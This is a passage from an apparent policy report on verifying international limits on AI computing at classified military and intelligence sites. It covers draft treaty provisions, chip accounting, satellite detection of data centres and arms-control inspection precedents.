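The existing exclusions are also weaker precedents than they appear. The recital in the EU AI Act gives two main reasons for leaving out military AI: the EU treaties make national security the sole responsibility of member states, and public international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in military activities. The first reason is about the limits of the EU's powers, which would not restrict states negotiating their own treaty. The second is, if anything, an argument for such a treaty. These rules also do not limit how much AI anyone may run, so a government that exempts its army from a risk assessment has not ruled out a count of the army's chips.

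### How a draft treaty treats classified sites

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has no military exemption from declaration. Under Article V, each state must place every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility. Within 120 days it must register the location, type and number of the chips, with serial numbers where available and details of how they are connected, and it must update the register at least every 90 days. Each planned transfer of chips requires 14 days' notice and the approval of the agreement's technical body. Venado, the Los Alamos supercomputer, would be far above the threshold. So might the mobile data centres planned for front-line troops, whose commanders would presumably not want to give a rival two weeks' notice of a move. (The draft lets a state report emergency transfers afterwards.)

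The threshold suits a limit on training much better than a limit on inference. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to perform the 10²⁴ operations at which the draft bans training runs, so a cluster of that size poses little danger under the draft. But by the earlier estimate, about a dozen H100s could serve 100,000 intelligence staff, and they would be legal and undeclared. A hundred separate sites of 16 chips would hold 1,600 H100-equivalents in total. Separate sites are awkward for training, but copies of a finished model can work independently. The draft forbids a state to break up a large cluster to evade the threshold, but an agency that had never assembled one would arguably comply.

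Article VII covers how the chips are used. States accept continuous verification at declared clusters, which may include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and rerunning declared work. The article's fifth paragraph allows different treatment for sites that are sensitive for national security, which might include more automated checks, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security during visits. Scher and colleagues explain that armed forces and intelligence agencies "may not want any monitoring of their data centers", some of which exceed the threshold without doing any AI work. They insist that someone must still verify those sites, and they concede that special treatment could make the agreement look unfair.

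This compromise depends on equipment that barely exists. Scher and colleagues believe that owners could probably bypass today's remote monitoring, and they cite an estimate that chip mechanisms able to withstand covert cheating by a state would take two to five years to develop. Until those mechanisms are ready, they expect to need either on-site inspectors or a shutdown. The third paragraph of Article VII requires a state to power off its hardware when the available methods cannot give enough assurance. Together, these provisions would leave an intelligence agency to choose between admitting foreign inspectors and switching off its system, a choice the fifth paragraph was meant to avoid.

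An inference limit would be harder to verify at secret sites than a training limit. The draft lets states keep running existing models, so the verifier at such a site mainly has to rule out training. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to check that nobody is creating a new model than to check that an existing one is not doing dangerous work, and they say it is unclear how difficult monitoring inference would be. They designed their compromise for sensitive sites to check for training.

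The draft also gives the United States and China a way to block inspections of their own military facilities. A state that suspects another may request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of a suspected site. The host must grant access within 24 hours once the agreement's Executive Council approves. The council approves inspections by consensus and starts with only these two countries as members, so either could veto a request, but a smaller country without a seat could not.

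One of the listed methods, remote deactivation, conflicts directly with current American policy. Article VII allows it so that the Executive Council could disable chips whose use it cannot verify. The White House memorandum of June 2026 orders agencies to ensure that no company or adversary "possesses the capability" to disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on. Because the council acts by consensus, China alone could not lawfully switch off American chips. But the switch would be in the hardware, and a hostile intelligence service might find out how to trigger it. Scher and colleagues also mention, but do not adopt, an option in which American and Chinese officials install switches that let either side permanently shut off the other's clusters. The memorandum would bar such switches from any system it covers.

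### Why states refuse to open their sites

A government may have perfectly ordinary motives for refusing, such as bureaucratic habit or a wish to cheat. Political scientists have also offered an explanation that applies to governments that would honestly keep an agreement. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman set it out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, a 2020 article in the *American Political Science Review*. The argument has five steps:

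1. Arming is expensive, so two rivals could both be better off if they agreed to arm less and kept roughly the same balance between them.
2. Each would gain by cheating while the other complied, so neither will sign unless it can detect cheating early enough to respond.
3. Where satellites and other distant methods are insufficient, detection requires access to the other side's facilities or records.
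4. The same access exposes weaknesses that a rival could exploit in a later crisis or war.
5. An agreement is therefore possible only if some level of access is high enough to reveal cheating and low enough to leave the host secure.

The last step can be written as a condition. Let *a* be the smallest amount of access that would detect a serious violation in time, and let *b* be the largest amount that the host can grant before the danger outweighs the value of the agreement. A deal requires

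*a ≤ b*

If *a* is greater than *b*, two states that both want a limit and intend to comply will still fail to agree. Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in three very different cases: Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers' arms competition between the world wars, and the Cold War.

The fourth step matters most for classified inference. It applies whenever a host believes that inspectors' findings will reach people who plan for war against it, even if the host does not think the inspectors are spies. The White House memorandum directs American intelligence agencies to prioritize collecting information on foreign AI technologies, their uses and their governance. Any government that read it would assume that an American inspector's notes might reach those agencies, and American officials presumably assume the same about Chinese inspectors.

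The values of *a* and *b* depend on the technology. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) uses a comparison between missile silos and biological weapons by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, another political scientist. Silos are large, stay in one place and look like nothing else, so a rival can count them from above and *a* is small. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological agent, and the factory around it may be full of commercial secrets. An inspector has to go in and look closely, which raises *a*, and the host has more to lose from such a visit, which lowers *b*. This helps explain why the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing inspection system, although disputes over biodefence and export controls also played a part.

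Daley puts large training clusters between the two cases. They are big industrial sites that need a lot of power and cooling, but the same cluster may serve research, commercial products and military programmes. Inference on a classified network is closer to the fermenter. The installation can be small, the same server can translate intercepts or design a better AI model, and nearly everything around it is secret. A cap on chips has the best chance of meeting the condition because it is the least intrusive limit, and a ban on certain uses has the worst.

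The model may not apply here at all, because its first step assumes that both sides would prefer a limit. If a lead in AI could give one state a lasting and decisive advantage, the leader might refuse any limit, even with perfect, harmless verification. Secrecy would then be only one of several obstacles, and solving it would not be enough to produce an agreement. Daley accepts this objection and restricts his analysis to a more modest bargain, in which each side warns the other of very large training runs and both continue to develop AI.

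When negotiators cannot agree on how to verify part of a ban, they can leave that part out. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered the United States three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Distant instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspections meant to provide reassurance could also be used for spying. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which required intrusive inspection. An inference limit that exempted air-gapped military networks would follow the same pattern. The test ban's exemption was large, however, because it allowed both countries to continue testing weapons underground, which they did.

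### What an inspection could give away

Daley notes that a monitor checking a training run might learn how quickly a state can mobilise its computers, where the bottlenecks are and which sites support national security work. An inference site would reveal more, because its computers do the daily work of an army or intelligence agency.

The most basic secret an inspection could reveal is how much text an agency can process. By the rule of thumb used earlier, one H100 running a model with 100 billion weights can process about 1,000 tokens a second. An inspector who counted 1,000 H100s at a signals intelligence agency could calculate that the agency processes at most about 86 billion tokens a day with a model of that size, or 86 million intercepted messages of 1,000 tokens each. A rival that sent several times as many messages would know that the model had not processed most of them, and could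 send even more to hide the important ones.

Changes in token use over time would reveal the tempo of operations. If planners use a similar number of tokens for each target, the daily total rises and falls with the number of targets. A sharp increase might warn of an attack. Reporting every two weeks would hide the exact day, but not a month of preparation. Daley similarly argues that a series of summary figures on training could reveal the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments, especially when combined with satellite images and information about hiring and purchases.

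Prompts and documents in the system name the people, places and units that interest the agency. Even without reading them, an inspector might infer whose calls the agency is listening to from a model adapted to one regional dialect, or learn which areas its users examine from the logs of a mapping tool.

The site may also become a target. Article V of the draft by Scher and colleagues would require states to register the location of every large cluster and gather chips into fewer places. According to the draft's commentary, one advantage of consolidation is that the chips are easier to "surveil and strike in a crisis of confidence", since the prospect of a strike should deter violations. Article XII would permit military action, as a last resort, against hardware used to develop superintelligence. To a general, the same register would show adversaries where to strike the machines that help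 run air defence.

A visitor with physical access could leave with the model's weights on a portable drive. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) reproduces a directive from President Biden, rescinded in June 2026, which warned that foreign states might seek technical artifacts that make powerful AI much cheaper to recreate or use. Weights are an obvious example. A military version may also expose classified material if the agency trained it on any, because models can reveal details of the data used to develop them. Vought told agencies to assess this risk.

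Finally, an inspection would show which companies the military depends on, because serial numbers identify the chip maker and software identifies the model developer. A rival would then know which company to hack or pressure. It could also estimate how long the disruption might last from the Pentagon's move away from Anthropic, which took about half a year for most classified work. The White House memorandum criticises earlier "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and calls for a supply chain that an enemy cannot cut in wartime.

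Even the subject of an AI query can be secret. Suppose an intelligence agency used an AI model to find a mathematical weakness in a widely used encryption method. Its logs would contain thousands of requests about that method. If an inspector saw only the method's name, the inspector's government would know to stop using it, and the agency would lose the access it had gained. A ban on certain uses would require the agency to describe each workload and its purpose, and an honest description of this one would make the discovery useless.

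A vague description such as "mathematical research" would protect the secret but weaken the ban, since a project to improve AI models could be described the same way. The ban depends on telling the two kinds of work apart, but the verifier would have to take the agency's word for which one it was.

### Whether the secret can be separated from the proof

The usual reply is that an inspector does not need most of this information, so a state could prove the one fact that matters for compliance and hide the rest. For example, the agency that found the weakness in an encryption method might prove how many chip-hours it had used without naming the method. Arms inspectors have long worked under managed access, which lets a host shield secrets during a visit. Engineers are developing devices and cryptographic methods that would offer similar protection when computers are inspected.

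How well the reply works depends on the form of limit, because some limits require a state to prove a fact it wants to keep secret.

| Secret | Cap on chips held | Cap on computation used | Ban on certain uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | The verifier needs it | The verifier needs it | Needed to show that the list of workloads is complete |
| Tempo | Can stay hidden | The total for each period comes out | The time and length of each job probably come out |
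| Targets and questions | Can stay hidden | Can stay hidden unless the verifier reruns the work | At least the type of work comes out |
| Model weights | Can stay hidden | Can stay hidden unless the verifier reruns the work | At risk if the verifier tests the model |
| Suppliers | The chip maker comes out | The chip maker comes out | The model developer may come out too |

A cap on chips would expose the least. Verifying it would still reveal something about a country's computing capacity, but the parties could reduce the harm by reporting a national total instead of a figure for each site, or by proving only that the total is below the cap. Under a ban on uses, proving compliance would require much of the information a country wants to keep secret. For the most sensitive work, it may not be possible to prove compliance without revealing that information.

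Daley proposes judging such methods by a standard he calls filterability. The method itself must keep the fact of compliance separate from all other information, rather than rely on inspectors' promises to ignore what they see, and the host must be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. The parties would agree in advance on what an opponent might try, then test how much each method leaks after repeated use and when someone combines the results with other data. Daley points to recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks, but he calls it "conjecture" whether any method would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state.

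The draft by Scher and colleagues would have trouble meeting this standard. Its inspectors must pass on only what is relevant to the agreement, but Article X requires the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives or generates, without filtering. That provision reassures the two governments that nobody is hiding evidence from them. It also means that each would receive whatever inspections of the other's military sites added to the body's files.

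The protection also weakens over time, because a host has to consider both what a rival could infer from the data today and what better AI might extract from the same stored data in ten years. Daley argues that this can become a cycle. The host fears future inference and hands over less, the other side becomes less certain and demands more access, and the demand confirms the host's fear. Better monitoring technology could then make agreement harder, because the host judges each request by the worst use anyone could make of the answer.

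Domestic opponents can reinforce the cycle. During the test ban negotiations, critics pointed out that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off inside a large cavity. The method was real, but its effectiveness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and opponents chose the assumptions most favourable to cheating. An inference limit would invite similar disputes, for example over how much computation a check on electricity use could miss, for which Kimpson, Baker and Graham give widely differing estimates. Senators who opposed the treaty would quote the highest of these published figures, and supporters would quote the lowest.

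To limit such disputes, Daley recommends joint technical tests before governments settle on negotiating positions, with security-cleared panels for the sensitive parts. Scientists from several countries spent two decades testing ideas later used in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's verification system, and he thinks AI would need much shorter cycles. For classified inference, the first tests could use an unclassified copy of a military installation, with invented prompts and a publicly available model. Each side could then try to learn more from the other's reports than it was supposed to, before either puts a real secret at risk.

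## Counting chips and finding undeclared sites from outside

A government can check a rival's chip declaration without entering its military sites. It can add up the chips the rival has obtained and compare the total with the declaration, or it can search for the buildings that house them. The count can show that chips are missing from the declaration, but not where they are. Searching can locate individual data centres, but it can't establish how many others exist.

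### The unaccounted remainder

In supply-side accounting, the verifier estimates how many AI chips a state has acquired, through purchases at home, imports and its own factories, and subtracts every chip the state can explain:

*U = A − D − E − R*

Here *A* is the number of chips acquired, *D* the number declared, *E* the number exported, *R* the number retired (scrapped or broken beyond repair) and *U* the number unaccounted for. A large *U* gives the other parties reason to ask questions, but a *U* of zero is reassuring only if the other four figures are accurate.

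Suppose a verifier estimates from company accounts and trade records that a state has acquired one million chips. The state has exported 50,000, scrapped 50,000 and declared the other 900,000, so none appear to be missing. But the estimate could be wrong by 3 per cent in either direction. If the state actually acquired 1,030,000 chips, it has 30,000 undeclared chips, enough for three secret sites of 10,000 each.

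The error grows with the state's total stock, but the size of a hidden site that would cause concern does not. To rule out one hidden site of 10,000 chips in this example, the verifier has to know the total to within 1 per cent. To enforce the 16-chip threshold in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty by subtraction, the verifier would need a total accurate to within 16 chips in a million. New chips are easier to count closely because there are fewer of them. If the state buys 200,000 in a year, a 3 per cent error is 6,000 chips. Retired chips add uncertainty, because a verifier who did not see them destroyed has to rely on the owner's word.

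### Tracking chips one by one

Serial numbers let the verifier compare lists instead of subtracting estimates. The manufacturer records the number of every chip it makes, and each number must then appear at a declared site, in another country's register or in a record of destruction. If 30,000 chips are missing, the verifier knows which ones, when they left the factory and who bought them. A missing chip is as easy to identify in a stock of 20 million as in a stock of 1,000.

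Scher and Thiergart describe a version that needs no new technology. Owners register their chips and where they keep them, inspectors visit the declared data centres to check a random sample of the listed chips, and cameras watch for removals between visits. If 1 per cent of the 100,000 chips on a site's list are missing, an inspector who checks 300 at random has a 95 per cent chance of discovering that at least one is missing (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up such a registry in less than a year, but they have little confidence in most of their time estimates and assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001.

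They also doubt that ordinary serial numbers would withstand a hostile state. They prefer an identifier inside the chip, such as a secret cryptographic key or a physical irregularity that nobody can copy, and expect it to take one to three years. Many AI chips already have something similar, but it is unclear how well it would stand up to a determined government.

However, a sample only tests the register, so even an inspector who finds every chip on it learns nothing about unregistered chips. There are three likely reasons for a chip to be unregistered: someone bought it before the register existed, a classified programme bought it, or the state made it domestically.

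### Chips that already exist

Millions of AI chips were in use before anyone proposed to register them. The best public estimates of who owns them are in *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI started from the chip makers' revenue, not a count of chips, and divided the sales among buyers using analysts' estimates, company statements and capital spending. Nvidia, for example, has said that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI had to infer each one's share.

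Estimates of chip stocks have wide margins of error, even for a single company with no particular reason to hide anything. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the capacity of Google's own line of chips at almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. The 1.4 million between the low and high ends equals the capacity of 140 sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents each.

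The delay between a chip's sale and its use adds to the uncertainty. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimated that only about 16 million were running, assuming a chip takes three months to go from sale to operation. The other 4 million were presumably with server makers, in transit or waiting for installation. A verifier taking a first inventory then would have found about a fifth of the world's AI capacity outside working data centres.

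In *How to Catch a GPU* (July 2026), Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten use Epoch AI's data to work out how much of the world's stock of AI chips outsiders can trace. They report that 15.7 million of 20.2 million "chips", or 78 per cent, have a known corporate owner. The unit is almost certainly the H100-equivalent, because Epoch AI's total in that unit is about 20 million, and the 1.12 million they assign to China matches Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power. The number of physical chips could be quite different, since Epoch AI counts a million of Google's seventh-generation chips as 2.3 million H100s.

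Much of the stock can be traced because a few companies own most of it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents without a named owner, 3.36 million are outside China and belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the 4.5 million, leaving around a million unaccounted for. A million would fill a hundred sites of 10,000 each. But this is an upper limit on what someone could be hiding, and most of the chips probably belong to cloud companies and other businesses too small for analysts to follow.

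A limit would also make old chips matter for longer. In a growing market, new purchases soon far exceed the old stock. Epoch AI estimates, for example, that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much capacity in 2025 as in 2024. Once a cap slows sales, an error in the first inventory stays large relative to the state's total stock. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if tracking of new chips works, the parties only need to search for hidden chips when the agreement begins. That search would have to cover the whole existing stock at once.

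### Classified purchases

The unaccounted remainder probably contains few of the chips used for American classified inference. Epoch AI credits rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so the chips in Amazon's classified regions are probably among the 15.7 million, correctly traced to Amazon but not identified as used by a government. Chips that the national laboratories own, such as those in the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos, fall into a residual category called "Other".

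Outsiders know much less about where the chips are than about who owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had identified the sites of 15 per cent of the 20.2 million, though that project looked only for large, visible facilities. Even a known address would not show who uses a machine, because *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that many large AI machines serve remote customers.

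Nvidia's "sovereign AI" sales are a poor measure of what armies and intelligence agencies run. Nvidia uses the term for computing projects supported by governments outside the United States, which made up around 15 per cent of its AI sales in 2025. According to Epoch AI, companies appear to own most of this hardware.

Tracking chips by serial number would partly help with classified purchases. If Nvidia's records show 5,000 chips going to a server maker that will not name its customer, the other parties at least know where the trail ends and how many chips are unaccounted for. Washington could order an American company to identify the customer privately, but Beijing could not, and would have to accept an American summary of American records. Koopmanschap and Barten leave this problem of mutual checking out of their analysis.

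### Chips made at home

Chips that a country makes for its own use never cross a border, so they don't appear in foreign customs records. This mainly concerns China, where Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of new AI computing power, at least by rated speed. Epoch AI assigns all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers as a single group, so its figures don't separate chips bought by the People's Liberation Army from those bought by commercial customers such as online retailers.

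Outsiders cannot count the output of a known chip factory from a distance, so they would need inspectors or cameras at the factory. A secret factory is a smaller worry. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that no state could at present hide a plant capable of making leading AI chips, because such plants are so large and complex. The supply chain is also narrow. Only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 plants that fabricate leading AI chips.

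Estimates of China's total compute depend heavily on what they include. Epoch AI's figure is about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, while ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 2.8 million, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. ChinaTalk includes smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad, and Epoch AI's ownership total leaves out both. A treaty would have to define which chips count towards each country's total. Otherwise a chip in Malaysia that an American company owns and a Chinese company rents might count against three countries, or none.

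How much smuggling matters as a source of error in chip counts depends on the agreement. Epoch AI cites an estimate that more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips reached China illicitly in 2024, and doubts that smuggling could significantly narrow the American lead, which runs to millions of chips. That view is reasonable for a contest in total capacity, but under an inference limit, 100,000 chips would equip ten substantial secret sites.

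### Searching for the buildings

If chips are missing from the accounts, a government can look for them with its own satellites and intelligence services. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers as methods that need little or no help from the suspected state.

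Satellites find data centres largely by their cooling equipment. Ten thousand H100s give off about 10 megawatts of heat, and the plant needed to remove it looks out of place beside a fairly small building. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect sites above 10 megawatts. Sites a tenth of that size are much harder to detect because their cooling equipment resembles that of many ordinary commercial buildings.

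The evidence for this threshold is thin. It comes from a single project, in which the researcher Joshua Clymer built a classifier to recognise data centres. The classifier found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real threshold could be anywhere in that gap. Four misses also don't prove that small sites are undetectable, since a method that found 40 per cent of them would still miss four in a row about 13 per cent of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the number of large sites in the sample, so it is hard to know how reliable the perfect score above 10 megawatts is.

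Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that one study can show that detection is possible at 10 megawatts but cannot establish the smallest detectable site. More effort might find smaller ones, and intelligence agencies may have abilities that open research does not reflect. The threshold also applies only if nobody is trying to hide. If a state is hiding sites, they cannot rule out secret ones of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They describe this part of their analysis as very uncertain.

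Finding a site is also harder than recognising one. According to 404 Media, Epoch AI said of its satellite survey that some data centres would be too obscure to appear in news, rumours or existing databases, and that many sites below 100 megawatts "could add up to significant levels of AI compute". One hundred megawatts is ten times the threshold in *How to Catch a GPU*. The two claims are compatible, because an analyst has to know which part of the country to examine before recognising a site there. Searches also produce false alarms. If a search covers a million buildings and wrongly flags one in a thousand, someone has to investigate a thousand innocent sites.

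Even when analysts find a site, they can only estimate its size. Epoch AI's model of cooling capacity can be wrong by a factor of two, so a site that seems to hold 10,000 H100-equivalents might hold anywhere from 5,000 to 20,000. Converting cooling capacity into H100-equivalents will become less reliable as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart cite a trend of performance per watt growing by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If it continues, a 10-megawatt site with chips three years newer would have the capacity of about 40,000 H100s but look much the same from above.

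Electricity records provide a separate check. A data centre draws a high, fairly steady load day and night, and a power company would notice one drawing 10 megawatts. Some factories and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads, so the records can flag a site for attention but can't show that it is a data centre. Outsiders would also need the utility's cooperation or a spy to get the records. Wasil and colleagues suggest using a site's energy use to estimate how many operations it performs, but expect such coarse measurements to reveal only large violations.

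The number of candidate sites rises steeply as the minimum size falls. A 2023 estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite puts the number of data centres worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. An intelligence agency could study a thousand sites individually, but it could hardly do the same for 30,000, most of which would have no AI chips.

Construction workers, engineers, suppliers and neighbours can reveal things about a data centre that the building itself does not show, and an insider may know exactly what it runs. Wasil and colleagues propose legal protection, secure channels and cash rewards for people who report violations. Their model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. It paid $83 million to three people who reported that the bank Merrill Lynch was misusing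 customer funds.

This precedent is a poor guide to classified work. The Merrill Lynch informants reported to their own government. An analyst who told an international body about a secret computing site would be disclosing state secrets, and the host state would see a reward scheme as a foreign service recruiting agents. A treaty could oblige each state to permit such reports, but an employee would need great confidence in that promise. Sites too small for satellites to find also have fewer staff who could report them.

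Nuclear inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency already use satellite images in a more limited way, to check what states tell them and to plan visits. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* similarly recommends imagery as "one complementary layer" of verification. Under an inference limit, a suspicious image or a gap in the accounts could justify requesting a challenge inspection. Scher and Thiergart do not expect a verification system to rely on searching for secret data centres, though they think that might work if the parties cared only about sites with more than 50,000 chips.

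### What a missed site could do

A limit on inference is more sensitive to small sites than that. The earlier rule of thumb, two operations per weight for each token, also gives the output of a site of any size:

*tokens per second = (N × r × u) ÷ (2 × P)*

As before, *N* is the number of chips, *r* is the speed of each chip, *u* is the fraction of that speed achieved in practice, and *P* is the number of weights the model uses for each token. The table uses the earlier values of *P* = 100 billion, *r* = 10¹⁵ operations a second and *u* = 20 per cent, which give 1,000 tokens a second per chip.

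| H100-equivalents at the site | Power | Tokens per second | Tokens per day | Chance of detection from outside, without concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 kilowatts | 16,000 | 1.4 billion | Almost none from imagery or power |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 1 million | 86 billion | Poor |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 10 million | 860 billion | Mostly good |
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 100 million | 8.6 trillion | Good |

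A site of 10,000 chips, about the smallest that satellites can reliably find, could run 200,000 AI agents at once if each processed 50 tokens a second. The 30,000 chips missed in a 3 per cent accounting error could run 600,000 agents.

Actual output may be well below these figures, mainly because the chips have to read the model's weights from memory to write a token. A model with 100 billion weights at one byte each takes up 100 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes an H100 holds, so it needs at least two. Two H100s can read all the weights about 67 times a second, so with one user they write at most about 67 tokens a second. To reach the 2,000 a second that the formula gives, they have to serve about 30 requests at once, so that each pass through the weights produces 30 tokens. Reading a document is more efficient, since the chips can process many of its tokens in one pass.

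Secrecy makes it harder to keep the chips busy. A compartmented programme with five users sends few requests at once, and it cannot lend its idle chips to another agency on a separate network. Demand also falls at night and rises in a crisis. Long documents need extra operations that the formula leaves out. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token but must keep all of them in memory. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each would need 13 H100s to hold a single copy, so a site with 16 chips could run one copy and little else.

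Other factors raise the figures. Chips work faster with less precise arithmetic, and a model that uses 10 billion weights per token needs only a tenth of the computation of one that uses 100 billion. Memory also differs between chips that a treaty might treat as equal. Nvidia's H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and better memory, and IFP, an American think tank, notes that it performs better at inference. A verifier who knew the exact number of chips at a site could still misjudge its output by a factor of several.

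### A known building with unknown users

Remote sensing works best on sites that nobody is hiding, and the US Army is planning several. J News Network's *Army offers land at nine bases for power plants and data centers* (2026) reports that on 19 November 2026 the Army invited companies to build both on nine of its bases, including Fort Bragg in North Carolina and Fort Hood in Texas. Cook's *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (2026) reports that the leases would last 25 years. The Army will not consider a data centre without a power plant, and each site must be able to run for at least 14 days if the public grid fails.

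Commercial satellites will easily find these buildings, but the images will not show what the machines inside are running. Scher and Thiergart doubt that imagery can even distinguish a data centre with AI chips from one without.

An earlier project shows how closely military and commercial work may mix. In March 2026 the Army conditionally selected the investment firm Carlyle to build a data centre at Fort Bliss, Texas, and another company to build one at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026) calls both "commercial". The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Carlyle would use most of the capacity at Fort Bliss and the military would have a more secure portion. An Army spokesperson said in Truthout's *Wall Street Is Pairing Up With the Army to Build Data Centers* that the developers would pay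 their rent in computing capacity instead of cash and could sell the excess commercially.

The Army wants Fort Bliss to start at about 100 megawatts and to reach 3 gigawatts by 2029. At one kilowatt per chip, 3 gigawatts would power about 3 million H100-equivalents. If the military's portion were 1 per cent, it would have 30,000, enough for 30 million tokens a second by the formula above. If the portion later rose to 5 per cent, the building would look the same from outside, so the other parties to a treaty would have to rely on the lease, the operator's records or an inspection.

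This arrangement makes sense for the Army because it has spare land, private investors pay for the construction, and a base protects the servers. The Air Force has a similar programme, and Arnold Air Force Base's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions* explains that private companies will own and run the data centres on its land.

A few very large data centres on Army bases would fit Scher and Thiergart's recommendation to gather AI chips into a small number of sites, so that inspectors have fewer places to monitor. But Scher and Thiergart also warn that states may resist inspections of data centres that run classified networks, and that monitoring military sites carries security risks. These warnings are reasons to keep AI computing away from sensitive military facilities. At Fort Bliss, for example, inspectors would have to enter an armoured division's home base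 to count a commercial company's chips.

A military base can admit foreign inspectors. Two of the nine on the Army's list, Pine Bluff Arsenal and Blue Grass Army Depot, once stored chemical weapons, which the United States destroyed under international inspection. But an inspection is easier if the host can keep visitors away from everything else. The Army could require developers to put its own machines in a separate building with its own electricity meter, and to give the commercial halls an entrance that avoids the rest of the base. Inspectors could then count the commercial chips directly, and the other parties could use the meter readings to estimate a rough upper limit on the number of military chips. Bids for the nine bases are open until 18 January 2027, so the Army can still write these conditions into the leases.

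## How inspectors gain access to military nuclear and chemical sites

Pine Bluff Arsenal and Blue Grass Army Depot admitted foreign inspectors because the United States had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997 that bans chemical weapons. The inspectors watched the Army destroy stocks it had already declared. A limit on AI inference would also have to deal with sites that a government has not declared or does not want inspectors to enter. Arms control offers four precedents: the convention's rules for inspecting suspected sites, a clause that lets governments withdraw submarine fuel from nuclear inspection, an American right to refuse nuclear inspectors, and instruments that measure a secret object but display only a yes or a no.

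### Challenge inspections and managed access

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, published as *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, lets any member request a challenge inspection of any place under another member's control, declared or not. The request must include the information behind the suspicion and goes to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its members, or 31, decide within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The requesting country and the country to be inspected have no vote. No single country can therefore block an inspection, whereas the United States or China could do so under the draft AI agreement by Scher and colleagues.

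*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, part of the convention's verification annex, sets the timetable. The deadlines below apply to an undeclared site when the host gets the shortest permitted notice.

| Hours after notice | Stage |
|---|---|
| 12 | Inspectors arrive at an airport or other point of entry |
| 24 | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 48 | Inspectors reach the perimeter |
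| 120 | The host lets them in |
| 204 | The inspection ends, unless the host agrees to extend it |

The host can keep inspectors outside for up to five days after receiving notice of an inspection. At most declared facilities, however, it must let them in within 39 hours of notice, so a state that declares a site has much less time to prepare.

Inside the site, inspectors work under managed access, which allows the host to remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking whether certain listed chemicals are present. The host may also ask the inspectors to pick a share of the buildings at random instead of seeing them all. In return, it must make "every reasonable effort" to show that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the accusation, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway. It may not use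 national security as an excuse to conceal a violation.

The inspectors may record only facts relevant to the accusation, and none of them may be a national of the accusing state or the host state. The accusing state can propose an observer, but the host may refuse. The final report assesses how well the host cooperated and goes to every member, so the other governments can see if the host stalled.

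As of July 2025, nobody had requested a challenge inspection, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The Center for Nonproliferation Studies noted that the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations without requesting one. In April 2018, a week after a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma, a US-led coalition bombed sites it associated with Syria's chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), a law journal article, argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection instead.

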